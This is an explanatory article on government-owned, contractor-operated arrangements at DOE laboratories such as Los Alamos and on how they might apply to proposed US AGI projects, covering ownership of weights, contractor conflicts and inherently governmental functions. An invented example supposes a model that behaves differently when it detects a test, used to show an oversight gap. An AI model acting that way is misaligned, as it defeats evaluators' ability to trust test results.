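# Government-owned, contractor-operated AGI projects: who answers for what

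## What "government-owned, contractor-operated" means

At a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) site, the government owns the land, buildings and equipment, and a contractor employs the staff and runs the work. Nearly all the US Department of Energy (DOE) national laboratories are run this way, including Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs. Under several proposals, a private AI company or a laboratory operator would likewise run a US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work.

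Governments have other ways to get research done. An agency can run a site with its own managers, as DOE does at the National Energy Technology Laboratory. It can pay a contractor to work on the contractor's own premises, as the Air Force does with the policy research organisation RAND. Or it can buy equipment from a company that has no role in managing the laboratory. For example, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous part of DOE that oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories and plants, announced in July that Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build two supercomputers for Los Alamos on an NVIDIA platform (NNSA, 2026).

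A purchase works well when the buyer can describe the product beforehand and refuse it if it falls short, which open-ended research rarely allows. Under a GOCO arrangement, the government buys management, often for decades, and has to supervise the work as it happens.

### Operating contracts and research centers

People often use "management and operating (M&O) contract" and "federally funded research and development center (FFRDC)" in place of GOCO, though neither means quite the same thing. GOCO describes who owns the property and who employs the people. An M&O contract is a legal instrument, and FFRDC is a status that an agency gives to a research body.

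The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook, defines a management and operating (M&O) contract. Under the rewritten text, the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul*, the contractor operates, maintains or supports a research, development, testing or special production facility. The government must own or control the facility, so a leased site can qualify, and the facility must mainly serve a major programme of the contracting agency.

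The older wording, in *Subpart 17.6*, of the codified regulation, added four marks for recognising these contracts:

- The work needs government facilities.
- The government has to keep a close relationship with the contractor over matters such as safety, security and cost.
- The contractor keeps the work separate from its other business.
- The work is long-term and close to the agency's mission, and it has to carry on smoothly if the contractor changes.

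The FAR Council removed the list in its rewrite, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, but the Department of Energy's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025) still uses it. DOE says there that it is the only agency that has ever used the management and operating (M&O) authority. Besides laboratories, weapons plants run under M&O contracts, and in 1984 DOE lawyers approved this type of contract for the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency oil store.

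FFRDC status gives a research center more access to government data, staff and facilities than an ordinary contractor would have. In return, the research part of the *FAR Overhaul* requires the center to work in the public interest with objectivity and independence, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to the agency that sponsors it. The center may not use its privileged access to compete with private companies. This ban doesn't cover its parent organisation, which may still compete for other federal contracts.

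Twelve agencies sponsor 41 of these centers, according to Gallo's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report. DOE sponsors 16 and the Department of Defense ten. Twenty-six of the 41 are research laboratories, and the rest do policy analysis or systems engineering. Government ownership used to be more central to the concept. Criteria from 1967 required the government to own most or all of a center's facilities or fund them through the contract, and the report's 2020 edition still described FFRDCs as a type of GOCO. The 2026 edition describes them only as contractor-operated, which is safer because RAND and the non-profit MITRE run FFRDCs from their own offices.

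| Site or center | Government owns the site | M&O contract | FFRDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos National Laboratory (DOE) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pantex Plant, which assembles nuclear weapons (DOE) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jet Propulsion Laboratory (NASA) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Contractor-run Army ammunition plants | Yes | No | No |
| Project Air Force, at RAND (Department of Defense) | No | No | Yes |

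### Where the arrangement came from

The Army used this arrangement before the physicists did. As the United States armed for the Second World War, the Army paid for new munitions plants and hired industrial firms to run them. Hercules Powder, for instance, made propellant at a government works in Radford, Virginia. Most active Army ammunition plants still work this way, according to the encyclopedia article *Government-owned, contractor-operated*.

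In 1943 the government extended the idea to research by asking the University of California to run the new bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The government owned the site, buildings and equipment, and the university supplied the employees and managers, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage*. The federal government lacked the physicists to design a bomb and the engineers to manufacture one, so the Army Corps of Engineers managed the project and relied on universities and companies for the rest.

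Congress made the wartime arrangement permanent with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian body that took over the bomb programme. The Senate committee behind the bill wanted a government monopoly on fissionable material but also wanted to "gain the full advantage of the skill and experience of American industry", so the bill permitted management contracts for government-owned plants. DOE inherited those contracts when Congress created the department in 1977.

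In 1951 the AEC described the arrangement to Congress, comparing its contractors to the branch offices of an industrial company. The AEC remained legally responsible for the atomic energy programme, and was to have full access to information about the contractor's performance and as much power of control as it found necessary. The contractor was an established organisation with proven abilities, and was to use its own initiative and ingenuity as far as the law allowed. These principles conflict, because an agency that uses all its power of control leaves the contractor little room for initiative. If the agency holds back, however, it may not know what the contractor is doing in its name.

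DOE now uses this arrangement for most of its work. Contractors run 16 of its 17 national laboratories, and DOE manages the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, directly. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2026) reported in *National Nuclear Security Administration’s Management and Operating Contractors Generally Classified Subcontracts* that 90 percent of the department's mission is carried out under M&O contracts. According to the department's guide, these contractors have about 100,000 employees, while the department has about 14,000.

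### The parties, with Los Alamos as the example

Congress writes the laws under which the laboratory exists and approves its funding, usually as a separate line in DOE's budget for each M&O contract. It employs nobody at the site, but it can summon officials and send in its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

Agency headquarters means DOE and, for Los Alamos, NNSA within it. Headquarters holds the property for the government and sets the laboratory's missions and performance goals. Only the Secretary of Energy may authorise an M&O contract, in writing, and the Secretary cannot delegate that decision. Headquarters also approves large projects under a DOE order that GAO's *DOE Project Streamlining* examined in July 2026. The Deputy Secretary decides on projects of $750 million or more, and the NNSA Administrator decides on NNSA projects between $100 million and $750 million,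 though both may delegate. In January 2026 Los Alamos had 11 active projects above $50 million each, with a combined estimate of $6.1 billion to $7.3 billion.

The field office consists of the agency's own federal employees at the site, who monitor the operator's work day to day and report to NNSA. They do not manage the scientists. At DOE's science laboratories, the equivalent site office manager is the official point of contact with the operator, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Management and Operating (M&O) Contracting*, and usually acts as a contracting officer or that officer's representative.

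The contracting officer is the federal official with legal authority to sign, change and enforce the contract. If a senior official wants the laboratory to do something outside the contract, the contracting officer must amend the contract first. The officer must also review each M&O contract at least once every five years and consider whether a different contractor would do meaningfully better.

The operator is Triad National Security, LLC, the third since 1943, which won the contract in 2018. Triad was formed solely for this job. DOE generally insists on single-purpose companies because it shares sensitive information with them and wants to limit conflicts of interest. Triad owns neither the laboratory nor its equipment. It employs the director and staff, and it decides whom to hire, how to organise the research and what to buy, within the terms of its contract. The Supreme Court, in *United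 States v. New Mexico* (1982), found it "virtually impossible" to describe this kind of relationship in the standard legal terms for agent and principal. The contractors follow the government's general direction but have substantial autonomy in operations and purchasing.

The research non-profit Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California own Triad, choose its board and share its fee. DOE normally requires parent organisations to guarantee the operator's performance, since a company that exists for a single contract has little of its own to lose.

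The staff are Triad's employees rather than civil servants. Most would stay if Triad left, because the workforce at an M&O site normally carries over from one contractor to the next. DOE is therefore involved in matters such as pensions, which an ordinary customer would leave to the employer. Contractor employees also do the laboratory's AI research. Horwath (2026) reported in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* that Los Alamos and Sandia, another contractor-run weapons laboratory, are to lead 13 projects under the Genesis Mission, DOE's $5 billion programme to speed up science with AI.

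Subcontractors come last in the chain, and there are many of them. They own their businesses, employ their own workers and sign with the operator, so the government usually has no contract with them. Between December 2023 and January 2025, Triad and the Honeywell company that operates the Kansas City weapons-parts plant issued more than $1.6 billion in fixed-price subcontracts alone. When the DOE Office of Inspector General asked the Honeywell company for a list of its subcontracts, the company listed 14,006.

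### The case for the model

The original argument for this arrangement, and still the main one, is that it helps recruit talent. The DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* traces the design to the wartime need to recruit leading scientists. Gallo explains that contractors can recruit in ways an agency cannot because many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to them. This freedom is limited, since DOE reviews what its contractors pay their executives.

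Continuity is meant to help with recruitment too. Scientists are more likely to join a laboratory that will still be there in ten years, and staff who stay come to know what the agency needs. An FFRDC agreement lasts up to five years, but the sponsor can renew it repeatedly. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. But a contractor with decades of experience at a site is hard to replace, and the FAR Council acknowledges in its *FAR Overhaul* that the government often has limited ability to do so.

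Supporters also expect contractor scientists to speak more freely than officials can. Sandia National Laboratories describes its own scientists and engineers as largely insulated from political pressure and able to act as "honest brokers". The way such laboratories are funded gives some reason to doubt this. Of the $31.8 billion that FFRDCs spent on research and development in fiscal year 2025, $31.3 billion came from the federal government, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers*. An adviser with one customer has a motive to keep that customer happy, and a long contract weakens that motive but doesn't remove it.

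DOE's contractors designed and built every warhead in the US nuclear arsenal, and their laboratories have regularly produced Nobel laureates. It is harder to tell how much the contract form contributed to these results. DOE attributes the Manhattan Project's speed to its reliance on industry and universities, but the project also had a wartime claim on money, materials and people that no peacetime laboratory has. The federal government directly manages only one of the 17 laboratories, so there is little to compare the contractors with.

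### What counts as an accountability gap

Having so many parties involved can create accountability gaps, which are decisions or harms for which nobody can make any party explain, pay or change course. Neither shared responsibility nor a bad outcome is enough to count as a gap. If Congress can make an official testify, DOE can cut the operator's fee, or someone can halt the project, some accountability exists, even if it is weak.

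In March 2025 the Secretary of Energy directed that officials be able to delegate approval of projects costing up to $300 million. DOE's Office of Science has since given laboratory directors that authority for 20 projects at nine laboratories. The directors work for the contractors that manage the projects, so a contractor's employee now approves milestones on its own projects. GAO warned that this could reduce federal oversight.

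If one of these projects runs far over budget, DOE can demand an explanation, because an FFRDC must disclose its affairs to its sponsor. It can also take back the approval power. Its control over payment is the weakest of the three powers because the government reimburses the contractor's costs. Taxpayers would therefore bear most of the overrun, although DOE could reduce the contractor's fee. On paper, these powers leave no gap in accountability, but each depends on federal staff noticing the trouble in time, and GAO has been reporting inadequate oversight of M&O contractors for more than 30 years.

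## AGI proposals that would rely on contractors

Since 2024, several authors and one commission that advises Congress have proposed or predicted a US government project to build AGI. Almost all of them expect private companies to do the work, but most say little about the terms. Whether such a project would count as GOCO depends mainly on who owns the computers and the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained AI model and let anyone with a copy run it. It also depends on who employs the researchers and who decides whether to go ahead with a training run, the computation that produces the weights.

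### Five proposals

The best-known proposal is in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The Defense Department might deal with AI companies as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or the government might form a joint venture with AI companies and the big cloud providers, so the researchers probably wouldn't be on the military's payroll. A few hundred of them would move to a secure site. Once the emergency had passed, the companies could sell civilian products, much as Boeing used its bomber technology to build the 707 airliner.

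These two arrangements would divide ownership differently. A defense contractor usually develops a product with its own staff and sells it to the government, while partners in a joint venture share the assets in whatever proportions they agree. Aschenbrenner leaves the choice as "a story for another day", but he argues that no chief executive should control an AI system far smarter than people. In one of his examples, a project leader gets ambiguous safety results just as intelligence arrives that China has stolen the weights, and someone must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. Aschenbrenner wants a government chain of command for such decisions, but doesn't say where the company's managers would fit in it.

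In a footnote he concedes that this would be "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies may help make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. Contractor employees do assemble whole warheads at the Pantex Plant, but they work on a government site and the government owns the warheads. A Boeing-style AGI contract might not require a government site or government ownership of the AGI.

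In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on relations with China, recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. It asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to fund AI, cloud and data-center companies through multiyear contracts. Agencies could use that authority under almost any division of ownership between the government and the companies.

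In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argued that the public, civilian Apollo programme is a better model for AGI than the Manhattan Project. Their reason was that the Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at a single weapon, whereas AGI will have many uses. But contractors did much of the work on both projects, and choosing between them doesn't settle who would own an AGI or run the site.

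Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*. Both work at Gladstone AI, which advises on AI and national security. They concluded that if one department oversaw a national project, it would probably have to be DOE. Most of the energy, defense and security specialists they asked doubted that the government could run such a project day to day, because AI moves quickly and needs fast commitments of people and money. DOE would therefore supervise at a high level and closely monitor only security, control of the AI systems and the integrity of the chain of command. AI companies would supply the expertise through a public-private partnership. The project would need a new data center, because teams studying whether an existing one could be made secure enough had provisionally concluded that it couldn't.

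The Gladstone plan, by Harris and Harris, differs most from DOE's laboratories in its funding. The largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost 20 percent of the federal government's discretionary budget, and Harris and Harris doubted that Congress would match that. They suggest that private investors keep paying to develop AI capabilities and receive the profits from any model the project can sell securely. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund. At a DOE laboratory, the government reimburses the costs and no investor has a claim on the product. Under the Gladstone plan, investors would gain or lose money depending on whether a model was judged safe to sell.

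*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. The partners would buy advanced chips together, build a computing cluster in the United States and train frontier models on it, starting with a pilot. Belfield's example is the F-35 fighter programme, which Lockheed Martin leads and in which subcontractors in the participating countries do part of the work. The US government would make the final decisions after notifying or consulting the others, and its security agencies would protect the site. People in the participating countries could use the model through a central service, or licensed organisations there could receive copies of the weights.

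Belfield compares this plan with a purely private project and a purely national one, and ranks it first on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. The F-35 is an ambiguous precedent because Lockheed assembles the aircraft in a Fort Worth plant that the Air Force owns, so "like the F-35" could describe a GOCO site or an ordinary purchase.

The last proposal is much smaller. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research organisation, calls on the Commerce Department to sponsor a new FFRDC. The center would test AI models, develop standards, look for security risks and advise on export controls. It might train small models as experiments, but it would not build an AGI. The main reason for using a contractor is pay. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice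 the pay limit for most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times that limit. A prototype would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. FAS compares the full version to an existing center with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

| Proposal | Computers and weights | Researchers' employer | Decision to train | Left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Project" | Companies or a joint venture | Companies or a joint venture | A government chain of command | Which of the two forms, and who holds the weights |
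| The commission's programme | Not stated | Not stated, though companies would get contracts | Not stated | Nearly everything except how to pay |
| Gladstone AI's project | A new secure data center, owner not stated | Mainly AI companies | Not stated, though someone must be able to halt the work | Who owns the site and the weights, and who can order a halt |
| The allied partnership | The partners buy the computers, and licensed bodies may get copies of the weights | Apparently the partner companies | The US government, after consultation | Who owns the original weights, and what a departing partner keeps |
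| The Commerce Department center | Its own or rented computers, and no frontier weights | The center's operator | Small experiments only | Who would own the site |

As written, none of the five proposals is for a GOCO project. Gladstone AI's comes closest, and would become one if DOE took ownership of the new data center. Aschenbrenner and Belfield describe defense partnerships, which might or might not use a government site. The commission recommended a spending power. The Commerce Department center would be an FFRDC, and some FFRDCs work from offices their operators own.

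### What a forecasting workshop expected

*The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The organisers asked them to assume that, by the end of 2035, someone in the United States develops an AI system that makes research on AI algorithms ten times faster. The participants then estimated the probability that a government-led project would build and acquire the first such system.

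The organisers counted a project as "government-led" only if the government decided whether and when development started or stopped, acquired the finished model, and decided how to use it. The company could keep a copy. A project would not count if the White House received daily reports on a company's training run and could stop it, but let the company finish and release the model, because the government would not have acquired it. A law requiring companies to hand over a copy of any militarily important model would not count either, because the government would have had no say over the training.

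The participants' average estimate was 34 percent. Their 90 percent confidence intervals averaged 11 to 61 percent, which is wide enough to cover both "unlikely" and "more likely than not". The policy experts, at 40 percent, thought a government-led project more likely than the forecasters did, at 28 percent. The participants also split the 34 percent among five forms:

- a consortium of two or more laboratories under government coordination (14 percent)
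- a single private company under a voluntary contract (9 percent)
- a single government laboratory (4 percent)
- nationalisation, with a project moving from a company to a government laboratory partway through (4 percent)
- legal compulsion of a single company (3 percent)

Four participants favoured the consortium because they thought the government would not want to choose one AI company over the others. Four participants, possibly including some of the same people, rated the government laboratory lower because such laboratories are far behind the companies in computing power and especially in talent.

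This list has no separate category for GOCO projects. The organisers counted any laboratory with majority government ownership as a government laboratory, and gave Lawrence Livermore, which a contractor operates for DOE, as an example. A single GOCO site would therefore fall under the 4 percent for a government laboratory, although a consortium could also include GOCO laboratories. The 9 percent for a private contractor covers work in the company's own laboratory, so it is not the probability of an AI project organised like Los Alamos.

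These figures are the opinions of a small group, and discussion barely changed them. The organisers also showed participants data on comparable past projects. The government had led 78 percent of the very expensive ones but only 23 percent of notable AI developments, so the forecast depends heavily on which of these an AGI project resembles. Participants also thought public opinion and company lobbying made nationalisation unlikely, a part of the forecast that has quickly become outdated.

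### Public ownership becomes a live question

On June 5, 2026, President Trump confirmed that officials were discussing government stakes in AI companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) described a plan under which OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that would let Americans share in AI companies' profits. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a 50 percent public stake the same week, and Trump said the two were not far apart on economics. A month later, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the stake would be 5 percent of each leading company in OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's version.

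Such a stake is nearly the reverse of a GOCO arrangement. The government would own part of the company, and the company would still own the laboratory. A 5 percent shareholder cannot order a company to stop a training run, and even a 50 percent shareholder has votes rather than title to the weights. A government that earns money from a company also has a reason to regulate it gently. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI might want such gentle regulation, along with protection from Chinese competition and from their own difficulty making a profit.

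Others want the government to take over the AI companies completely. In October, Ackerman (2026) argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and that the country cannot leave it to oligarchs. Belfield points out that to force a takeover, the government would have to either pay the market price, which could run to trillions of dollars, or seize the companies and face strong legal and political opposition.

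The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) predicts "soft nationalisation" instead. The companies would stay private but operate under security clearances and reporting duties, and give the government priority in a crisis. The argument starts from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 over military uses of its models. An executive order later set up a voluntary 30-day process for officials to examine new frontier models before release. It gave the government earlier access but no ownership and no formal power to approve the models. By the forecasting workshop's definition, this isn't a government-led project.

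The policy analyst Adam Thierer rejects all these versions in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that hard and soft nationalisation share the premise that AI is too important for competitive markets, which he sees as a way to find out which ideas work. Once the government co-owns AI systems, he argues, officials must decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, and they are likely to choose worse than competition would. He adds that government control of communications technology has endangered both free speech and innovation, and he prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulation.

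The concern about picking winners applies directly to a GOCO project, because an operating contract goes to one winner, often for decades. Closing down competition is less of a concern, because one government site could exist alongside a commercial industry as long as the government didn't restrict private training to protect its own project. Some advocates want to go that far. In the fourth of the five phases of Belfield's plan, the remaining private projects could join the partnership, and chipmakers might sell their most advanced chips only to the partnership for a time.

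### Who owns the essential assets

DOE's contractor-run laboratories already do a good deal of AI work through the Genesis Mission. In October 2026 the department announced that the programme's first year would include 297 projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Despite the title, the projects apply AI to science, and none of the proposals for an AGI project describes anything like them.

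Companies supply much of the Genesis Mission's technology. Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others are contributing $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). The credits buy the laboratories time on other organisations' machines, so the laboratories own nothing more when the credits run out. Money is tight even at this scale. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes how the programme's chief, Darío Gil, had to deny reports that his office was diverting other research funds to it.

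Under an agreement announced in January 2025, OpenAI installed the weights of one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The government owns the machine and its contractor, Triad, operates it, so the hardware follows the usual GOCO pattern. But OpenAI had already trained the model, so the laboratory's scientists can run a copy of it, but the laboratory did not gain the ability to train a successor.

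The main mismatch between the weapons laboratories and an AGI project is how much the government would keep if it changed contractors. At Los Alamos, the government owns the site, the equipment and the nuclear material, and most of the staff would stay if the contractor, Triad, left, so the government can change contractors and keep nearly everything it needs.

In AI, the companies own the weights, the training methods and most of the computers. Belfield observes that a few large companies hold almost all the chips, talent and data that frontier training requires. Aschenbrenner notes that the companies used to publish their most important methods and now keep them secret. The researchers would be hard to transfer too, because much of their pay comes as company shares, which a government site can't offer.

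The wartime precedent is weaker here than it first appears. In 1943 the government was also short of expertise and had to borrow it from universities and industry, but nobody had yet built an atomic bomb. Scientists created the valuable assets at Los Alamos, on government property and at government expense, so the government owned them from the start. An AGI project would begin with assets that private investors have paid for and companies already use to earn money.

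Weights are also easier to duplicate than plutonium, so the company that trained a set of weights may still have an identical copy even if the government owns them. The workshop's definition of a government-led project explicitly allowed for this. A GOCO contract would therefore need to specify who may keep copies, where, and for what purpose, in addition to giving the government title to the weights.

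The government could avoid part of the problem by building its own data center and having a contractor train new weights there. It would then own the data center and the weights, but not necessarily the methods, since the contractor would bring those from its commercial business, along with the people who understand them. If the agency later dismissed the contractor, it might have nobody on site who knew how to improve the model. A replacement could bring its own methods, but only if a second company was equally capable and willing.

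The government also has bargaining power, because the companies need its help with electricity, building permits and access to foreign markets. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Belfield thinks a company can protect its weights from a determined foreign state without the government's help. An agency that negotiated while the companies still needed this help could ask for more than access to a finished model, such as a licence to the methods or the right to pass them to the next operator.

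### An invented example

The following project is invented to show how the rules for contractors would apply in a concrete case.

A federal agency builds a data center on government land. It owns the site, the chips and the weights of every model trained there. A leading AI company wins the contract to run the site and creates a subsidiary, the operator, solely for that purpose. The operator hires the researchers, some of them from the company, and carries out the training runs. The agency reimburses the operator's costs and pays it a fee that varies with the agency's rating of its performance. Federal employees in an on-site field office oversee the work.

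The company is the operator's parent organisation. It appoints the operator's board, guarantees its performance and collects the fee. It also keeps its commercial business, training its own models on its own computers and selling them to the public.

Formally, this looks much like Triad's arrangement at Los Alamos, except that the parent company sells AI, whereas none of Triad's owners sells nuclear weapons. If a researcher at the government site finds a way to cut the cost of training by a third, the discovery could be worth more to the company than years of fees. The ban on FFRDCs competing with private companies would not solve this problem by itself, because it doesn't cover the parent organisation or address what employees remember after moving back to the commercial side.

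The conflict could also affect safety. Suppose that halfway through a large training run, the operator's researchers find signs that the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose also that the operator is about to release a commercial model trained with the same method. Stopping the run would delay the project and might reduce the operator's fee, and news of the problem would hurt sales of the commercial model. The agency owns the weights and has the right to stop the run, but its field office learns about the test results from the operator.

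## Which decisions the government may not hand to a contractor

A federal agency can pay a contractor to do most kinds of work, even designing a nuclear warhead, but only federal employees may make certain decisions, whatever the contract says. Lawyers call these decisions, and the tasks that amount to making them, inherently governmental functions. In an AGI project, this rule would help determine whether, for example, the contractor could start a dangerous training run on its own authority.

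### Where the rule comes from

The Federal Activities Inventory Reform (FAIR) Act of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as one so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. That definition is nearly circular, but the Act adds that these functions involve discretion in applying the government's authority or value judgments in making its decisions. Examples include binding the United States by contract or order and having ultimate control over federal property, including intangible property. Gathering information for officials and advising them normally don't count. The Act also requires agencies to publish a yearly list of work that their employees do but companies could do instead.

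The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the President, already made a similar distinction in Circular A-76. Agencies had to keep inherently governmental work in-house and open commercial work to competitions, in which their own staff could bid against companies. Congress blocked new competitions in 2009.

The most detailed guidance is *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011), from the Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP), part of OMB. It uses the FAIR Act's definition and lists 24 examples, such as commanding troops, setting agency policy, awarding contracts and approving a contractor's award fee. The original addressed only civilian agencies, but OFPP (2012) corrected it to cover defense agencies too.

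Agencies apply the doctrine through the FAR, the government's purchasing rulebook, which bans contracts for inherently governmental functions. *Part 7—Acquisition Planning* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Schwabe, shows that the 2025 rewrite of the FAR kept this ban and its 20 examples with only small changes in wording. The FAR Council deleted the rules for A-76 competitions and didn't add combat to the examples, although OFPP had put combat on its own list in 2011. Agencies have used the new text under temporary deviations. In June, OMB (2026) announced the first proposals to make the rewrite permanent. *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) notes that the proposals give no date for final rules.

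### The two tests

When a function isn't on any list, OFPP expects the agency to apply two tests. A function that meets either one is inherently governmental.

Under the sovereign-power test, some acts belong to the government by their nature, however little discretion they involve. Examples include arresting someone and representing the United States in an intergovernmental body.

The discretion test covers decisions that commit the government to one course of action when others are available. A contractor may still make such a decision if existing policies or orders set the range of acceptable choices and officials oversee the decision meaningfully and give final approval where necessary. Officials must also be able to override the contractor. OFPP accepts that contractors routinely decide which techniques to use, which research options to explore and how often to test.

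The same decision can therefore be lawful or unlawful for a contractor to make, depending on what the agency did beforehand. Suppose an operator decides how many of the government's chips to use for an experiment. If the agency has set a ceiling and reviews the results, the decision is ordinary research management. Without a ceiling or review, the operator could commit a large part of the project's budget to an approach that no official chose.

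OFPP also advises agencies to divide a function into tasks. For instance, a contractor may collect data on another contractor's performance and recommend a rating, but a federal employee must assign the final rating.

### Work that contractors may do under closer supervision

OFPP calls some work "closely associated" with inherently governmental functions. Examples are helping to draft regulations, inspecting sites and giving officials legal advice. Contractors may do this work, but the agency must first give special consideration to using its own employees. If it still chooses a contractor, it must limit the contractor's discretion, deal with conflicts of interest and assign enough qualified staff to supervise the work.

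A "critical" function is one an agency needs to carry out and keep control of its mission. Contractors may do much of this work too, as long as the agency has enough expert employees to understand what it needs, judge the results and keep critical operations going if the contractor defaults. Training models would clearly be critical to an AGI project, but the agency would find this condition hard to meet because AI companies control the methods and talent.

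The Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP) forbids federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), like other contractors, to perform inherently governmental functions. With proper oversight, they may do critical work and work closely associated with those functions.

About 30,000 people sent OFPP a form letter asking it to reserve all critical and closely associated work for federal employees, along with the maintenance and repair of weapons systems. About 240 others sent a form letter warning that managers would become too reluctant to use contractors. OFPP kept the narrower definition. If OFPP had accepted the larger group's proposal, the contractor-run weapons laboratories could hardly have continued as they are.

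### Who can enforce the rule

The executive branch mostly enforces the rule against itself. Under the FAR, an agency official must give the contracting officer a written determination that the planned work includes no inherently governmental functions. OMB can review and change an agency's decision. OFPP also expects agencies to keep checking after they award a contract, and to take work back if they can't otherwise regain control of it. But OFPP's policy letter states that nobody can use it to challenge the government in court.

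Outsiders have only a few limited ways to challenge the government's use of contractors. The FAIR Act lets companies and unions challenge an agency's yearly list, but the agency itself rules on the challenge. Bidders can protest to GAO, which in 2006 rejected an argument that Army contracts for armed guards in Iraq unlawfully gave military functions to contractors. The air traffic controllers' union fought for years against the use of contractors at small airport towers, but in 2011 a federal appeals court held that the union lacked standing because it hadn't shown the kind of harm that would let it sue.

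A court ruling that a function is inherently governmental under a constitutional test would not necessarily stop the executive branch from contracting it out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance*. Someone who believed that an AGI operator was making the government's decisions would probably have to persuade the agency, OMB or Congress rather than a court.

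### The constitutional limit

The Constitution separately limits the power that Congress can give to private bodies, under the private nondelegation doctrine. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a scheme in which coal producers proposed minimum prices, because a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

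Courts still disagree about how much control the government must keep. In 2022 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled against a private horse-racing authority because the Federal Trade Commission could check its rules against the statute but couldn't reject them on policy grounds. Congress amended the law within weeks to give the commission that power. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the Federal Communications Commission's use of a private company to estimate how much money a telephone and internet subsidy fund needs. Critics argued that the commission approved the estimates without scrutiny, but the Court ruled as it did because the commission kept the authority to decide.

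These cases concern private bodies with power over other people. An operator that trains models for the government at a government site has little such power, so the doctrine would rarely apply. It could apply if Congress let the operator decide which of its competitors could train large models, or write binding safety standards for them.

### How nuclear weapons work divides the decisions

Only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, DOE must get the President's express consent at least once a year to produce them. The operators' employees design and assemble the warheads and make their parts, but a federal official decides whether the country will have them.

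Contractors come closest to the government's most important decisions in the annual assessment of the nuclear stockpile. President Clinton introduced it in 1995, after the United States had stopped explosive nuclear testing, and Congress made it a legal requirement in 2002. The directors of Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are employees of the contractors that operate those laboratories. Each year they must assess whether the warheads their laboratories are responsible for are safe and reliable, and whether any problem requires an underground nuclear test.

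The directors send their reports to the Secretaries of Energy and Defense and to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the two departments. The secretaries may add comments but must forward the reports unchanged to the President, who passes them to Congress. Another law, from 1997, forbids anyone, including the President's representatives, to stop a director from giving professional views to the President or Congress.

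The directors can say that a test is necessary, but they can't order one. This fits the FAIR Act, which normally treats advice as work that contractors may do. The advice is unusually powerful, though, because if a President ignored a director's warning, Congress would have the same report.

### When officials only ratify

An official can formally have the final say and still add nothing to the decision. Under OFPP's policy letter, a contractor therefore shouldn't do a task if its role is so extensive, or its work so close to a finished government decision, that it effectively pre-empts the official's judgment. To avoid this, the agency needs enough trained employees throughout the contract to evaluate the contractor's work independently.

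The President gets advice on nuclear weapons from several sources. The law requires each laboratory to have a "red team" of experts challenge its assessment, and the commander of US Strategic Command, a military officer, reports separately. Warhead designers at Los Alamos and Livermore can also question each other's work. The two laboratories are not fully independent of each other, because the University of California has had a share in running both, but they have decades of experience and data from real nuclear tests.

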